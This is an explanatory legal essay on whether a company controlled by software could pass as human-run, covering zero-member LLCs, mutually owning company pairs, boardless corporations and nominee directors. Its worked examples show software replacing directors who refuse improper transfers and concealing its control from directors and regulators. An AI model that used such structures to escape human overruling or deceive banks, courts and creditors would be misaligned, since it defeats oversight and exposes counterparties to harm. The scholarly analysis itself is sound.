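# Could an AI-controlled company pass for a human-run firm in banking, courts and customer dealings?

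## What is an AI-controlled company, and what would it mean to pass for a human-run one?

An AI-controlled company is a legal entity whose decisions come from software that no human has both the right and the ability to overrule. It may still have a name, a bank account, employees and a lawyer. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki calls such a company an "algorithmic entity" and warns that it could hide what it is by hiring people for the tasks that software cannot do. Whether that would work depends partly on features of company law that apply to every firm.

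### How a company acts

LoPucki defines a legal entity as anyone or anything that the law recognizes as a legal actor. Human beings, corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies qualify, but ships, animals and trademarks do not. An entity can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Lawyers call this set of capacities legal personhood, and having it does not imply having a mind. The law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, describes legal personhood as a convenient abstraction. Lawmakers mostly treat organizations "as if they were individuals" instead of writing separate rules for how a partnership holds land or how a company goes to court.

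A company can't act by itself, so someone has to act for it, for example by signing a lease or telling the bank to pay a supplier. If that person has authority, the act counts as the company's own, so the company owes the rent on a lease they sign. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that the people who act for a company must therefore be individually identifiable, because otherwise nobody can tell whether someone with authority caused the company to act.

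The debts belong to the company too. If it fails, creditors can take what the company owns but usually not the owners' houses. People often overestimate this protection, which is called limited liability. Bayern notes that owners are not liable for the company's wrongs merely because they own it, but they remain liable for their own. An owner who drives the company van into a cyclist, for example, is still liable. Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding the owners liable where someone has used the company for fraud or injustice. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, raises the concern that similar protection for AI would let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". If a company has no human owner, a court that pierced its veil might also find no one to hold liable.

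Owning a company, managing it and representing it are separate roles, although in a small firm one person often fills all three. Owners hold the shares and usually choose the managers. Managers make the decisions. In a corporation, the managers are normally a board of directors. In a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US form, the owners are called "members", and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out who decides. Representatives, such as the director who signs, the lawyer who appears in court or the worker behind the counter, deal with outsiders on the company's behalf.

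These roles can be quite separate. LoPucki gives the example of Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg held 55.9 percent of the votes in early 2017. The outside directors had a legal duty to act in the company's interest, but Zuckerberg could dismiss any of them without notice. A list of directors is therefore not enough to establish who controls a company, and the name on a contract is weaker evidence still. LoPucki counts a company as algorithmic even if it has human directors, as long as they follow the algorithm's instructions and have neither the right nor the ability to control it. Such a director would be a nominee, a person who holds an office in name and does what someone else decides.

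### AI as tool, manager and controller

People use phrases like "AI company" for at least three different arrangements. One is a human-run firm that uses AI. However much software such a firm uses, people make the decisions, and the software drafts, sorts or calculates for them.

In an AI-run company, software manages the daily business, but a human, or an entity that humans own, can still overrule it. The one-person companies that China now promotes fit this description or come close to it. Xinhua's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026) describes Zhang Qianchao, who sells baseball caps abroad from Hangzhou with 80 AI agents. The agents monitor social media trends, design the caps and answer customers, and the business can produce more than 2,000 new designs a month. Other founders run companies that are closer to human-run. Yao Zhenguo, an analyst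 with ten years in finance, uses AI to do small firms' accounts in 15 minutes, compared with five hours for a traditional team.

The Shanghai government's *Yangpu unveils 1-year support package for OPC startups* (2026) uses "one-person company" loosely, to mean an AI-driven business built around a single founder who uses the technology as a virtual team, typically with fewer than ten people. In June 2026, a central government action plan called for faster cultivation of such companies, according to Xinhua's *China's "city of the future" builds hub for AI-powered one-person companies* (2026). The number of support communities for their founders rose from around 90 in March to more than 800 by the end of August.

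The legal scholar Junhai Liu argues that Chinese policy documents use the label inconsistently (*Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Some apply it to sole proprietors, who have no limited liability and do not gain it by adopting the label. Others apply it only to registered companies with a single human shareholder. In either case, heavy use of AI does not change the legal form of the business or make the software a shareholder or director.

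If a founder like Zhang arranged for the software to go on trading, then gave up the shares, the passwords and any power to change the code, the result would be an AI-controlled company, provided the arrangement held. Whether company law permits this is a question for the next section. To be in control, a person would need both the right and the ability to overrule the software. A cloud provider that can switch off the server has no right to run the business, and a shareholder who holds the votes may be unable to find or stop the software, so neither is in control. Nor does a hired director overrule the software by refusing to sign if it can replace him the next morning. LoPucki's test is slightly stricter. It requires that the algorithm make the entity's decisions without human participation and that its human creator no longer be able to modify it, so a company whose founder kept a secret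 back door would fail it.

An outsider may find these arrangements hard to tell apart. A customer who works out that software wrote an email learns that the company uses AI, but so do many human-run firms. An AI-run company differs from an AI-controlled one only because a person can intervene, and that person may never do so.

The software itself is not a legal person in any of these cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on AI and legal responsibility, notes that no AI system is one yet, and LoPucki classifies algorithms as property. At least four US states prohibit AI personhood. But according to Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, the researchers Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre see little protection in such bans, because an AI-controlled company would be an ordinary company with software in charge. The company would be the legal person,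 and it would own or rent the software.

### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" means different things in law and computing. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal, and whose authorized acts bind that principal. In computing, an AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. Zhang's 80 AI agents are agents only in the computing sense.

*Law at the Speed of AI* explains that a corporation can be a principal or an agent because it is a person in law. Software generally cannot be either, since it is not a person. Bayern cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard 2006 summary of American agency law, under which programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, its user bears the consequences, as with any other tool.

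An AI-controlled company's lawyer and warehouse worker can therefore both be its legal agents, even though the software that instructs them is legally equipment. Since no human is using the software, the company itself is the natural candidate for its user. Liu similarly proposes a default rule for Chinese courts under which the consequences of AI-enabled business conduct fall on the company that deploys the system and benefits from it.

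### Where the question came from

The idea of an ownerless company is older than the software that might run one. Bayern credits it to the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares. By 2014, Bitcoin, an online currency with no central operator, had made it possible for a program to take payments and pay its bills without a bank account in anyone's name.

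Bayern's example was a network of vending machines. The software hires someone to install or refill a machine, verifies that the work is complete and sends the money. It uses human labor as one more input, like disk space. For dealings that require legal personhood, he proposed a zero-member LLC, a company that no longer has any owners but continues under its operating agreement. It could make contracts, own property, open a bank account and hire a lawyer. He conceded that the AI of the day probably could not work out how to respond to a lawsuit, but thought that it could pay a lawyer to do so. On the whole he welcomed the idea, partly because a business with no owner to enrich might charge less.

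LoPucki adopted much of this legal analysis but came to the opposite view of whether anyone should try it. He argues that a company gives an algorithm an identity behind which it can hide what it is. Without a company, a program can encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in bitcoin, but it cannot lease an office, open a bank account, sue a debtor or order goods and have them shipped. It could pose as a human, but forging a human identity is a crime, the program would always risk discovery, and business partners expect to meet the same person again. A company has none of these drawbacks. Anyone can lawfully form one, in some places within an hour. People in business deal with companies every day, and no one finds it strange when a company sends a different employee to the next meeting.

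LoPucki lists what the business needs: the entity, the algorithm, a computer, internet access and the money to pay for them. He claims only that a company with these "might be virtually indistinguishable from one controlled by humans", because either kind could hire human agents and employees to open bank accounts, conduct interviews, meet customers, appear in court and do whatever else was necessary. He infers this from how firms ordinarily work and did not test any of these tasks, which are not equally easy to delegate. Serving customers in a shop doesn't require knowing who owns it, but someone opening a company's bank account should expect to be asked who the owner is.

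### Indistinguishable to whom, and after how close a look?

Whether an AI-controlled company is indistinguishable from a human-run one depends on who is looking and how closely. Four observers matter here: the bank, the court, the customer (along with suppliers and job applicants) and the state. A company that seems ordinary in routine dealings may be less convincing once someone asks for documents.

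Ordinary dealings involve the least scrutiny. The observer sees emails, payments and perhaps a person at a desk, and has no reason to wonder who is in charge. In an identity check, the observer also wants names and documents. Banks must carry out a version of this called customer due diligence, which means checking who the customer is and who owns and controls it. The aim is to find the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever the paperwork says.

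Some official checks test whether a company has enough staff, not who controls it. One Chinese entrepreneur told Xinhua that, to get an internet business license, his company had to prove that three persons in charge had paid social insurance through it for at least a month. A solo founder would have to hire at least two more people before applying, while an AI-controlled company with three human figureheads might well qualify.

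The deepest scrutiny comes from questions that someone must by law answer truthfully, as a witness does under oath. LoPucki gives an example from securities law, which requires anyone who owns or controls more than 5 percent of a US public company to disclose their identity and voting power. In the example, an AI-controlled company owns 51 percent of an investment firm, which owns 40 million shares, or 40 percent, of a public company. The AI-controlled company must report 51 percent of that holding, or 20.4 million shares. It need not mention the software, which is not a person. But a controlling holder that named no human behind it would arouse suspicion and probably prompt an investigation.

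It could install human nominees as its own shareholders to avoid this. But if the nominees really controlled it, they could remove the software. If they did not, their statement that they held "sole voting power" would be false. LoPucki, who made the concealment claim, concludes that an AI could control a public company in secret "only by committing securities fraud".

An AI-controlled company passes if it gets through a given depth of scrutiny by a given observer without revealing more than a comparable human-run firm would. The comparison has to be with real firms, including the many whose human owners hide behind companies and nominees. The table shows what each observer would examine, and the later sections test each combination of observer and depth.

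| Observer | Ordinary dealings | Identity check | Questions with a legal duty of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Payments, calls and letters about the account | Who the customer is, and who owns and controls it | Formal declarations about ownership and the source of funds |
| Court | Filings and hearings through a lawyer | Whether the company exists and who may speak for it | Sworn testimony and orders to produce documents |
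| Customer, supplier or job applicant | Orders, complaints, interviews | A search of the company register, or a request to meet whoever is in charge | Disclosures that a seller or employer must make |
| State | Registration, fees, tax returns | Who formed, owns and directs the company | Investigations and securities filings |

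## Can the law already put software in control of a company?

Under US law, a person can probably hand control of a company to software today, although the argument rests on the wording of statutes rather than on any court ruling. The most direct route is the zero-member LLC that Bayern proposed in 2014, but critics doubt that the law would allow an LLC to remain without members. Other routes supply every owner and office-holder the law requires and are harder to challenge.

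### How Bayern's method works

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. A person, the founder, registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as a specified piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the LLC.
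4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

Most of this is ordinary company law. Anyone can form an LLC with one member, and an LLC can own computers and copyrights. Only the operating agreement is unusual. Bayern's idea is that a contract can make legal consequences depend on almost anything observable. For instance, a lease can tie the rent to a published price index, although nobody thinks of the index as a party to the lease. In the same way, an operating agreement can tie a company's acts to the output of a program. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*.

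A court must be able to verify what the software decided. A careful founder would name the program in the agreement and define what counts as a decision, for example a message signed with a particular cryptographic key. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts already enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can make this one as precise as necessary.

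The software doesn't have to be intelligent. Bayern and colleagues describe a storage service that takes online payments, rents space from providers such as Amazon and retrieves customers' files, all by fixed rules. They also imagine a wealthy founder who wants to preserve a digital archive forever and doesn't trust future trustees to do it. Even a company run by such a simple program would need a way to answer a lawsuit, because a court can enter judgment against a defendant who never responds. Bayern suggests the founder could hire a lawyer in advance, with authority only to defend the company.

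The software is still not a legal person, but whoever puts it in control of a company lets it use the company's rights. LoPucki accepts this part of the analysis and includes constitutional rights that US courts have recognized for corporations, such as the right to spend money on political campaigns. Bayern leaves those aside and claims only the basic powers of private law.

The software would use the company's rights without having any of its own, which would matter if the business failed. Since the software is one of the company's assets, a creditor with a judgment could in principle ask a court to seize and sell it along with the others. If the company ceased to exist, the software's output would no longer bind anyone.

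### Can an LLC survive without members?

The founder's withdrawal is the disputed step. Each US state has its own LLC statute, but several have adopted the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model law written by the Uniform Law Commission. Under that act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members.

A company can be left without members in ordinary circumstances. Bayern gives the example of a company that manages a family's assets. When the second parent dies, the operating agreement gives the children thirty days to become members, and the company has no members until one of them does.

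Bayern argues that a founder can contract out of the 90-day limit. The uniform act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the 90-day rule. If the list is complete, that rule is only a default that the agreement could replace. In 2014 Bayern conceded that the omission might be an oversight. The official comment to the act's 2013 revision, which he quotes, makes this less likely because it describes all the grounds for dissolution as defaults except those that involve a court or a state agency.

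State statutes vary. New York allows 180 days without members or any "other period" that the operating agreement sets. Nevada's rule is similar. According to the text on FindLaw, current to January 2025, the company must dissolve within 180 days of losing its last member, or within another period that its articles or operating agreement provide. Virginia has no default time limit and lets people form an LLC before it has any members. Virginia's statute fits Bayern's argument best, because a "period" after the last member leaves sounds like a deadline for finding a new one, and a court might well doubt that it can be indefinite.

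In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer rejects the zero-member LLC altogether. According to Bayern, who quotes him at length, Scherer argues that an LLC "ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He relies heavily on definitions, such as the one in New York's statute, which defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". LLC statutes are generally written on the assumption that either members or managers run the company. New York's refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer takes as a powerful signal that legislators meant human beings to have ultimate control. His broader argument is that courts would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it. LoPucki, who cites earlier posts by Scherer, also calls Bayern's reading questionable under both New York law and the uniform act.

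Bayern has good answers to the points about wording. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the statute sets out when an LLC can continue without members. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so the label does not by itself require a member. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades despite the words "him or her".

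Bayern's appeal to precedent is weaker. The drafters of the uniform act deliberately allowed "shelf" LLCs, which people register without members and keep until someone wants to use one. These show that an LLC can exist without members. But the founder of a zero-member LLC intends it to stay that way, unlike the creator of a shelf LLC, who expects a member to join. Bayern himself accepts this difference.

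He responds to the charge of absurdity by arguing that a dispute would probably reach court only after the company had been doing business for some time. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover who controls the owner and sue. It is hard to see what a court should do. If it undid the sale, it is unclear whether the seller would get the house back and keep the money too. It is also unclear what legal wrong the neighbors have suffered.

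The founder's heirs or creditors are more likely to challenge the company than neighbors are, because they would gain if a court held that the founder had never stopped being the owner. LoPucki expects claims of this kind against corporations that have issued no shares. Bayern agrees that the state could also regulate or dissolve such a company, as it can any LLC.

Losing in court would not shut the company down at once. Dissolution begins a stage called winding up, in which the company collects what it is owed, pays its debts and can still sue. This can take years, and people who were never members may carry it out. Bayern suggests an algorithm could also manage the winding up. This would give the software some extra time, but only to close the business.

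Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states had recently changed their law to accommodate businesses "operated entirely through computer code", which goes further than Bayern's argument requires. These changes make it harder to call software control of a company absurd, but they don't settle what an unamended LLC statute means.

### Two companies that own each other

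A founder can comply with the membership rule, rather than test it, by forming two LLCs whose operating agreements put the same software in control of both. Each company then becomes a member of the other, and the founder withdraws from both. Because each company still has a member, the 90-day limit never starts.

LoPucki calls this pair a "dyad". He has doubts about the zero-member version but thinks the dyad is probably possible in all or nearly all US jurisdictions, because their statutes let one company be a member of another. Scherer may not disagree, since Bayern quotes a 2017 post in which Scherer saw no provisions that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

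Corporate law has long restricted circular ownership because directors could use it to keep themselves in office. In Delaware, a subsidiary that holds shares in its own parent generally cannot vote them. Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically contain no such ban. In any case, the scheme doesn't depend on votes, since the operating agreements already assign every decision to the software.

Another method keeps human members with the right to overrule the software, but makes it nearly impossible for them to do so. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to join an LLC. Any new business decision or change to the operating agreement needs the consent of 990 members. The founder pays 20 of them a little more to promise always to vote no. That leaves 980 possible votes in favor, so nothing can pass unless at least ten of the 20 break their promise.

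He adds that a small group of sympathizers would usually be enough. Four people could remain as members, require their own unanimous consent for any interference with the software, and sign contracts not to interfere. Such a company is better described as AI-run, because the four could still agree to release one another from their promises and step in. But the arrangement is more secure than having one remaining member, who could rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the money.

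Outsiders would have trouble noticing any of these arrangements. An operating agreement is private, and to register an LLC under the uniform act, the founder files only a short certificate with basic details such as the company's name, address and registered agent (the person or firm that receives lawsuits and official mail). Later sections cover what states and banks ask about owners.

### A corporation without a board

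Bayern originally thought his method could not work for a corporation, because corporation statutes require a board of human directors. LoPucki disagrees, because Delaware's statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute itself or in the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate stated that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. The Delaware Secretary of State granted the charter.

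He uses this to build a corporate version of the dyad, in which Parent Corporation and Subsidiary Corporation manage each other. Subsidiary issues all its shares to Parent, which issues none. Neither company has a board, and one algorithm runs both.

LoPucki tries to resolve some remaining legal problems with the design. Delaware corporations are supposed to hold an annual meeting to elect directors, but failure to hold one does not invalidate what the corporation does. A few courts have held that the people who set up a corporation may own it even if it never issued shares, so a founder's heirs could demand control. To prevent this, LoPucki proposes making the founder a company too. That company would give up any remaining claim and then dissolve, so nobody could inherit one.

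Subsidiary could even sell its business or merge. The other side in such a deal usually wants a letter from the company's lawyer confirming that the company properly approved the deal. The lawyer would review Subsidiary's certificate and Parent's written consents, one as manager and one as sole shareholder. These papers would show why there was no board resolution, and they need not mention software.

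Many other states base their corporation law on the Model Business Corporation Act. Under that act, shareholders can make an agreement that "eliminates the board of directors" and gives its powers to someone else. According to the official comment, a single shareholder can do this alone, and the shareholder can be a company. Whoever takes over the board's powers also takes on a director's liability, but here that would be another company controlled by the same software. LoPucki finds that partnerships also work, since companies can be the partners.

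By contrast, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article on AI as a manager, interprets current law as requiring a corporation's managers to be human, but allowing other firms' managers to be legal persons such as companies. A filing office's acceptance of LoPucki's charter is some evidence for his view, but it would not bind a judge. A founder could avoid the dispute by choosing an LLC.

### Outside the United States

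LoPucki also compared eight jurisdictions elsewhere. His results, which describe the law as he found it in 2018, run from the most to the least receptive:

| Company type | Must it have an owner? | Can two of them own each other? | Human office-holder required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | Yes | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Yes | Weak prohibition | None |
| UK company | Yes | No | One director |
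| Chinese LLC | Yes | Yes | One director, one supervisor |
| German GmbH (limited liability company) | Yes | Yes | One director |
| Japanese LLC | Yes | Yes | A representative |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Yes | Yes | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | Yes | No | A managing director |

All eight required an owner from the moment of formation, which rules out the simple zero-member company. In LoPucki's reading, though, the owner could always be another company. Where two companies may not own each other, he suggests using an ownerless foreign company as the owner, or forming a circle of ownership across several countries.

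Six of the eight also required at least one human in office. LoPucki thinks this is less of an obstacle than it seems. India's designated partners, for example, file the required documents and are liable for penalties, but the statute gives them no power to direct the business. He concludes that, outside Switzerland and China, the required humans are mere agents whom the owner can instruct and replace at will. The next section covers how obedient such people are in practice.

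Several rows need updating or qualifying. The row on China is based on a 2005 law. LoPucki regarded China as difficult partly because supervisors, who check on the directors, served fixed three-year terms. The revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, reduces this obstacle by letting a small company go without a supervisor if all its shareholders agree.

The British row overstates how strict the United Kingdom was. LoPucki examined the ordinary company, which needs one human director, and proposed appointing two corporate directors to outvote that person. This works only if companies can serve as directors. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, but it was not yet in force when Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017. They find the limited liability partnership more permissive. It needs two members but no board, both members can be companies, and the members can agree to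 treat a program's acts as the partnership's own. The members would still have a few statutory duties, such as authenticating the accounts.

Bayern and colleagues maintain that the sole member of a German GmbH must be human, whereas LoPucki finds that it can be a company. LoPucki's view fits ordinary practice, since German corporate groups commonly own their subsidiaries outright. German scholars have argued about the memberless GmbH since 1915. One can arise if, for example, a company inherits the shares of its only member. The prevailing opinion is that it may exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. One objection to letting it continue is that nobody would be left to make decisions, and Bayern and colleagues point out that software might fill this gap. But software could not be a director, because German law reserves that post for humans. In 2016 the German Constitutional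 Court upheld a similar restriction.

Switzerland is the hardest place to put software in control of a company. *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Häusermann's direct reply to Bayern, examines Swiss law, and the joint article with Bayern summarizes the results. A Swiss corporation cannot own all its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, and every private-law entity must have a governing body of human beings. The directors may let software run the business, but if it causes a loss, a court might hold them liable as though they had made the decisions themselves. Anyone willing to serve as a director would probably want the shareholder to promise to cover such claims.

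A Swiss foundation never has members, but it still needs human trustees, normally at least three, and a public authority supervises it permanently. It must also benefit someone other than the software. A foundation that provided a free public archive would probably qualify, but one that existed only to keep a program running might not.

### Is one willing state enough?

US courts decide questions about who runs a company under the law of the state where it was formed, a rule known as the internal affairs doctrine. Bayern therefore argues that one permissive state would be enough, because a founder could form the company there and do business elsewhere.

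The rule has limits. LoPucki notes that California applies some of its own company law to businesses based mainly in the state, and that Japan and India have similar rules. Several European countries treat a business as unincorporated if it has its administrative center there but is registered abroad. So an AI-controlled company might be valid where it was formed but lose its protection in the country where it operated.

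Many companies choose Delaware law. In mid-2025 the state's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told its AI commission that an AI agent could raise money or buy companies, but probably could not start an LLC. Government Technology reports that she attributed this to the "human touches" in Delaware's corporate rules. She was discussing formation, which a human handles in Bayern's method, not what happens when that person later leaves. She also asked whether the state should let AI agents form LLCs. Fortune (2026) reports that Delaware has since proposed a separate type of company for AI, the AIC, which a later section examines.

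Judges have not settled the matter either. Bayern and his critics argue from statutes and analogies, and neither LoPucki nor Bayern relies on a decision about a software-controlled LLC. In 2019 Bayern did not expect answers about who could sue, and for what, until such companies appeared in practice. It is therefore plausible to read some statutes as allowing a zero-member LLC, but that reading is open to challenge. The pair of LLCs is harder to challenge, because a challenger could not simply point to a missing member and would have to persuade a court to look beyond paperwork that was in order.

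### What is the software's own legal status?

Software is legally a tool and cannot be anyone's agent, but it can make a binding contract for its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract between their users even if nobody looked at the terms.

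Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract likewise remains valid even if an electronic agent made it, so long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind. In an AI-controlled company, that person is the company, so if the software orders 500 cases of soft drinks, the company owes the supplier the price.

The outcome of a dispute over such an order would probably depend on authority. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, argues that Delaware courts would apply the same test to an AI agent's signature as to a manager's. A signature binds the company if its governing documents authorized it, or if the company gave the other side reason to think it was authorized. A program cannot hold authority as a legal agent does, so a court would be extending a test made for legal agents. But the operating agreement in Bayern's method is a governing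 document that authorizes the software's decisions in advance.

State bans on AI personhood take different forms. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article on AI and embryos, examines the reasons behind two of them, in Idaho and Utah. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to AI, along with animals, objects and elements of the environment. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of "person" in 2023.

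The wording of these laws does not cover an AI-controlled company, as Hoel and Aguirre observed of such bans. An opponent in Utah could argue that recognizing a company with nobody behind it amounts to recognizing the software. But that reasoning would also threaten the ordinary rule that a company is a legal person separate from whoever controls it.

As introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. A company that openly named its software as manager would violate it. Two LLCs that named each other as manager would present a harder case, because the manager on paper would be a company. A court would have to decide whether a program is "serving" as manager if the operating agreement obliges the company to follow it.

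## Which tasks need a human, and how could software direct the people it hires?

A software-controlled company still has work that software can't do, or that other people won't accept from software. The table covers eleven such functions under US law and practice.

| Function | Why it takes a human | Who can do it for hire |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the company | Practice: another company can usually be the founder, but a human normally signs for it | A lawyer or formation firm |
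| Receiving lawsuits | Lack of a body: the registered agent can be a company, but someone must be there to accept papers | A commercial registered agent |
| Getting a tax number | Law: the application must name a human who controls the company | Doubtful (see below) |
| Opening an account | Law: the bank must identify people behind the company | A director or signatory |
| Signing a lease | Practice: an electronic signature can bind the company, but landlords often want to deal with a person | A director or property agent |
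| Interviewing staff | Practice: applicants expect to meet someone | A recruiter |
| Meeting customers | Practice, and in a shop also lack of a body | Sales or shop staff |
| Handling goods | Lack of a body | Couriers and warehouse firms |
| Instructing lawyers | Practice: a lawyer wants to know who speaks for the client | A director or in-house lawyer |
| Appearing in court | Law: a company generally needs a lawyer | A licensed lawyer |
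| Testifying | Law: only a human can take the oath | A director or employee |

Some of these functions only require a person to do a job, as a courier or trial lawyer does, while others require a person to be in charge. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, asks each applicant for a tax number to name a "responsible party", a human being who ultimately owns or controls the business. A founder can truthfully name herself, but the company must report any change within 60 days, and once she has withdrawn there may be nobody to replace her. A hired director with real power over the company's money might be a defensible answer, but one who only follows instructions would not. Banks ask a similar question, which the next section covers.

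### Whom does a hired person represent?

A human representative must act for a principal that is a legal person, and the company is one. Legal agency arises when a principal shows that it wants someone to act on its behalf and under its control, and that person agrees. If the operating agreement makes the program's output the company's decision, a job offer emailed by the program is the company's offer. A warehouse manager who accepts it works for the company, gets authority from it and can claim wages from it.

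Nobody has to trace the manager's authority back to a human. The same is true in ordinary corporate groups, where staff work for a subsidiary owned by another company and may not know who controls the group.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on AI agents that hire people for physical tasks, suggests that a human user and an AI agent might both count as legal agents and pass work down a chain of command. That is hard to reconcile with the *Restatement*, which treats programs as tools. An AI-controlled company doesn't need this theory, because its workers are agents of the company.

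Whether the representative is personally liable depends largely on how she signs. If she signs a lease "for Northfield LLC", the landlord knows who the tenant is, and she doesn't owe the rent if Northfield stops paying. If she says only that she is acting for a client, Northfield is what the *Restatement* calls an unidentified principal, and she becomes a party to the lease alongside Northfield unless she and the landlord agree otherwise. She is also bound if she never mentions a client.

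A careful representative will therefore always name the company. Once she has, a hidden controller does not by itself make her liable for the rent, because the rule concerns only the principal's identity. She is still liable for her own wrongs, so if she tells the landlord that a human owner has approved the deal, knowing that there isn't one, he may be able to sue her for the lie.

A zero-member LLC also creates a risk for the people who sign on its behalf. Under the *Restatement*, someone who signs for a company that she has reason to know does not exist is normally bound herself. If a court accepted Scherer's view that a memberless LLC is no LLC at all, its representatives could face a claim that they are personally bound. The risk would be smaller if the court held only that the company had dissolved, because a company still exists while it winds up.

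### Directors who do as they are told

Couriers and shop workers routinely take instructions, but directors are supposed to use their own judgment, so LoPucki focuses mostly on directors. In his mechanism, an AI-controlled company owns the voting shares of a second company. It elects humans to the second company's board, tells them what to do, and replaces any who refuse.

He concedes that this kind of domination is "contrary to law in virtually all jurisdictions", because directors must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, but argues that it is common and effective. Venture capital funds, families, labor unions and governments all place people on boards to look after their interests. Lenders sometimes put a director on a borrower's board to block a bankruptcy filing. Such directors learn to serve whoever appointed them "while credibly professing" to serve the company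 as a whole.

Some nominee directors go further and agree to do whatever the client says. Offshore financial centers supply them on a large scale, sometimes under license, and LoPucki also found firms offering them in Britain and Japan. He cites press reports on the records of four tax havens, in which two people were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year could give each of 4,000 companies half an hour a year, so it is hard to believe that either director exercised much judgment.

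Nominee directors' contracts explicitly give the client control. One sample that LoPucki cites requires the director to act "only under the express written instructions" of the shareholder who benefits, and to resign within seven days of a written request. Others let the client end the arrangement at any time without giving a reason. A nominee can also sign a power of attorney, a document that lets the client act in the nominee's name. US tax investigators described this practice in a 2002 court filing about taxpayers with offshore companies.

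In Delaware, a majority shareholder can remove and replace directors by signed written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, so the shareholder does not have to rely on the promise to resign.

Nominees like these would be unsuitable for a public company, whose investors expect prominent and reputable directors. LoPucki thinks an AI-controlled company could recruit prominent directors too. Large public companies pay directors roughly $200,000 to $400,000 a year to prepare for and attend four to eight meetings, and well-known people already serve on boards that one shareholder dominates. The software could try to convince candidates that its control would not threaten their reputations, or it could simply not tell them about it. The disclosure rules on large shareholdings would still apply.

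A nominee firm may be harder to hire than LoPucki suggests. The sample contracts are written for a client with an owner behind it. Under international anti-money-laundering standards, countries should also require firms that supply directors to check who their clients' beneficial owners are, much as banks do. An AI-controlled company could recruit an individual directly instead of using a licensed firm, but that person would have less experience.

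### From appointment to replacement

Suppose software controls an LLC called Alder, which owns all the shares in a Delaware corporation called Birch. Birch wants to rent a warehouse, and the landlord insists on a director's signature. Alder signs a written consent appointing Ruth Hale as Birch's only director. Her contract requires her to act on written instructions from Alder and to resign within seven days if asked. Two days later, Alder emails her an instruction to sign a five-year lease. She signs for Birch, which now owes the rent.

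In June the software decides to move $400,000 out of Birch and into Alder. Birch has $450,000 in the bank and owes its suppliers $300,000, so the transfer would leave it unable to pay them. Hale refuses, because directors can be personally liable for stripping a company of money it owes to creditors.

Alder could ask Hale to resign and wait up to a week. It could also sign a second consent that removes her and appoints David Marsh. The consent takes effect as soon as Birch receives it, so Marsh might have the instruction the same afternoon. The lease continues because the tenant is Birch, not Hale.

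But Marsh has the same reason to refuse. Alder may have to try several directors, pay more, or promise to cover any claim against the one who agrees. Hale also still has her emails and knows why she lost the job.

### Duties, shadow directors and disloyal staff

Hale's refusal shows that a director's duty to the company matters most when the company may be unable to pay its debts. While Birch can pay, an instruction from Alder, its only shareholder, will seldom conflict with the company's interests. Nobody has much reason to sue over one that does, since Alder would not sue a director for following its own instructions. If Birch fails, a bankruptcy trustee who takes no orders from Alder can bring claims on Birch's behalf.

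Courts sometimes insist that the duty be real. A US bankruptcy court wrote in 2016 that a director installed by a lender to block a bankruptcy must still have the normal duties, and must sometimes vote for bankruptcy against the lender's wishes. But LoPucki quotes E. W. Thomas as writing that the "primary or ultimate loyalty" of most nominee directors is to whoever appointed them. Both can be true, because a duty that judges rarely examine may have little effect on what directors do day to day.

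All of this evidence comes from nominees who serve human clients. LoPucki sees no reason why the power to remove nominees would be less effective if software held it. One possible reason is that a nominee with a human client can expect investigators to pursue the client as well. In an AI-controlled company, the nominee might be the only human they could pursue. Someone who understood this would probably charge more or want the indemnity paid in advance, and might turn the job down.

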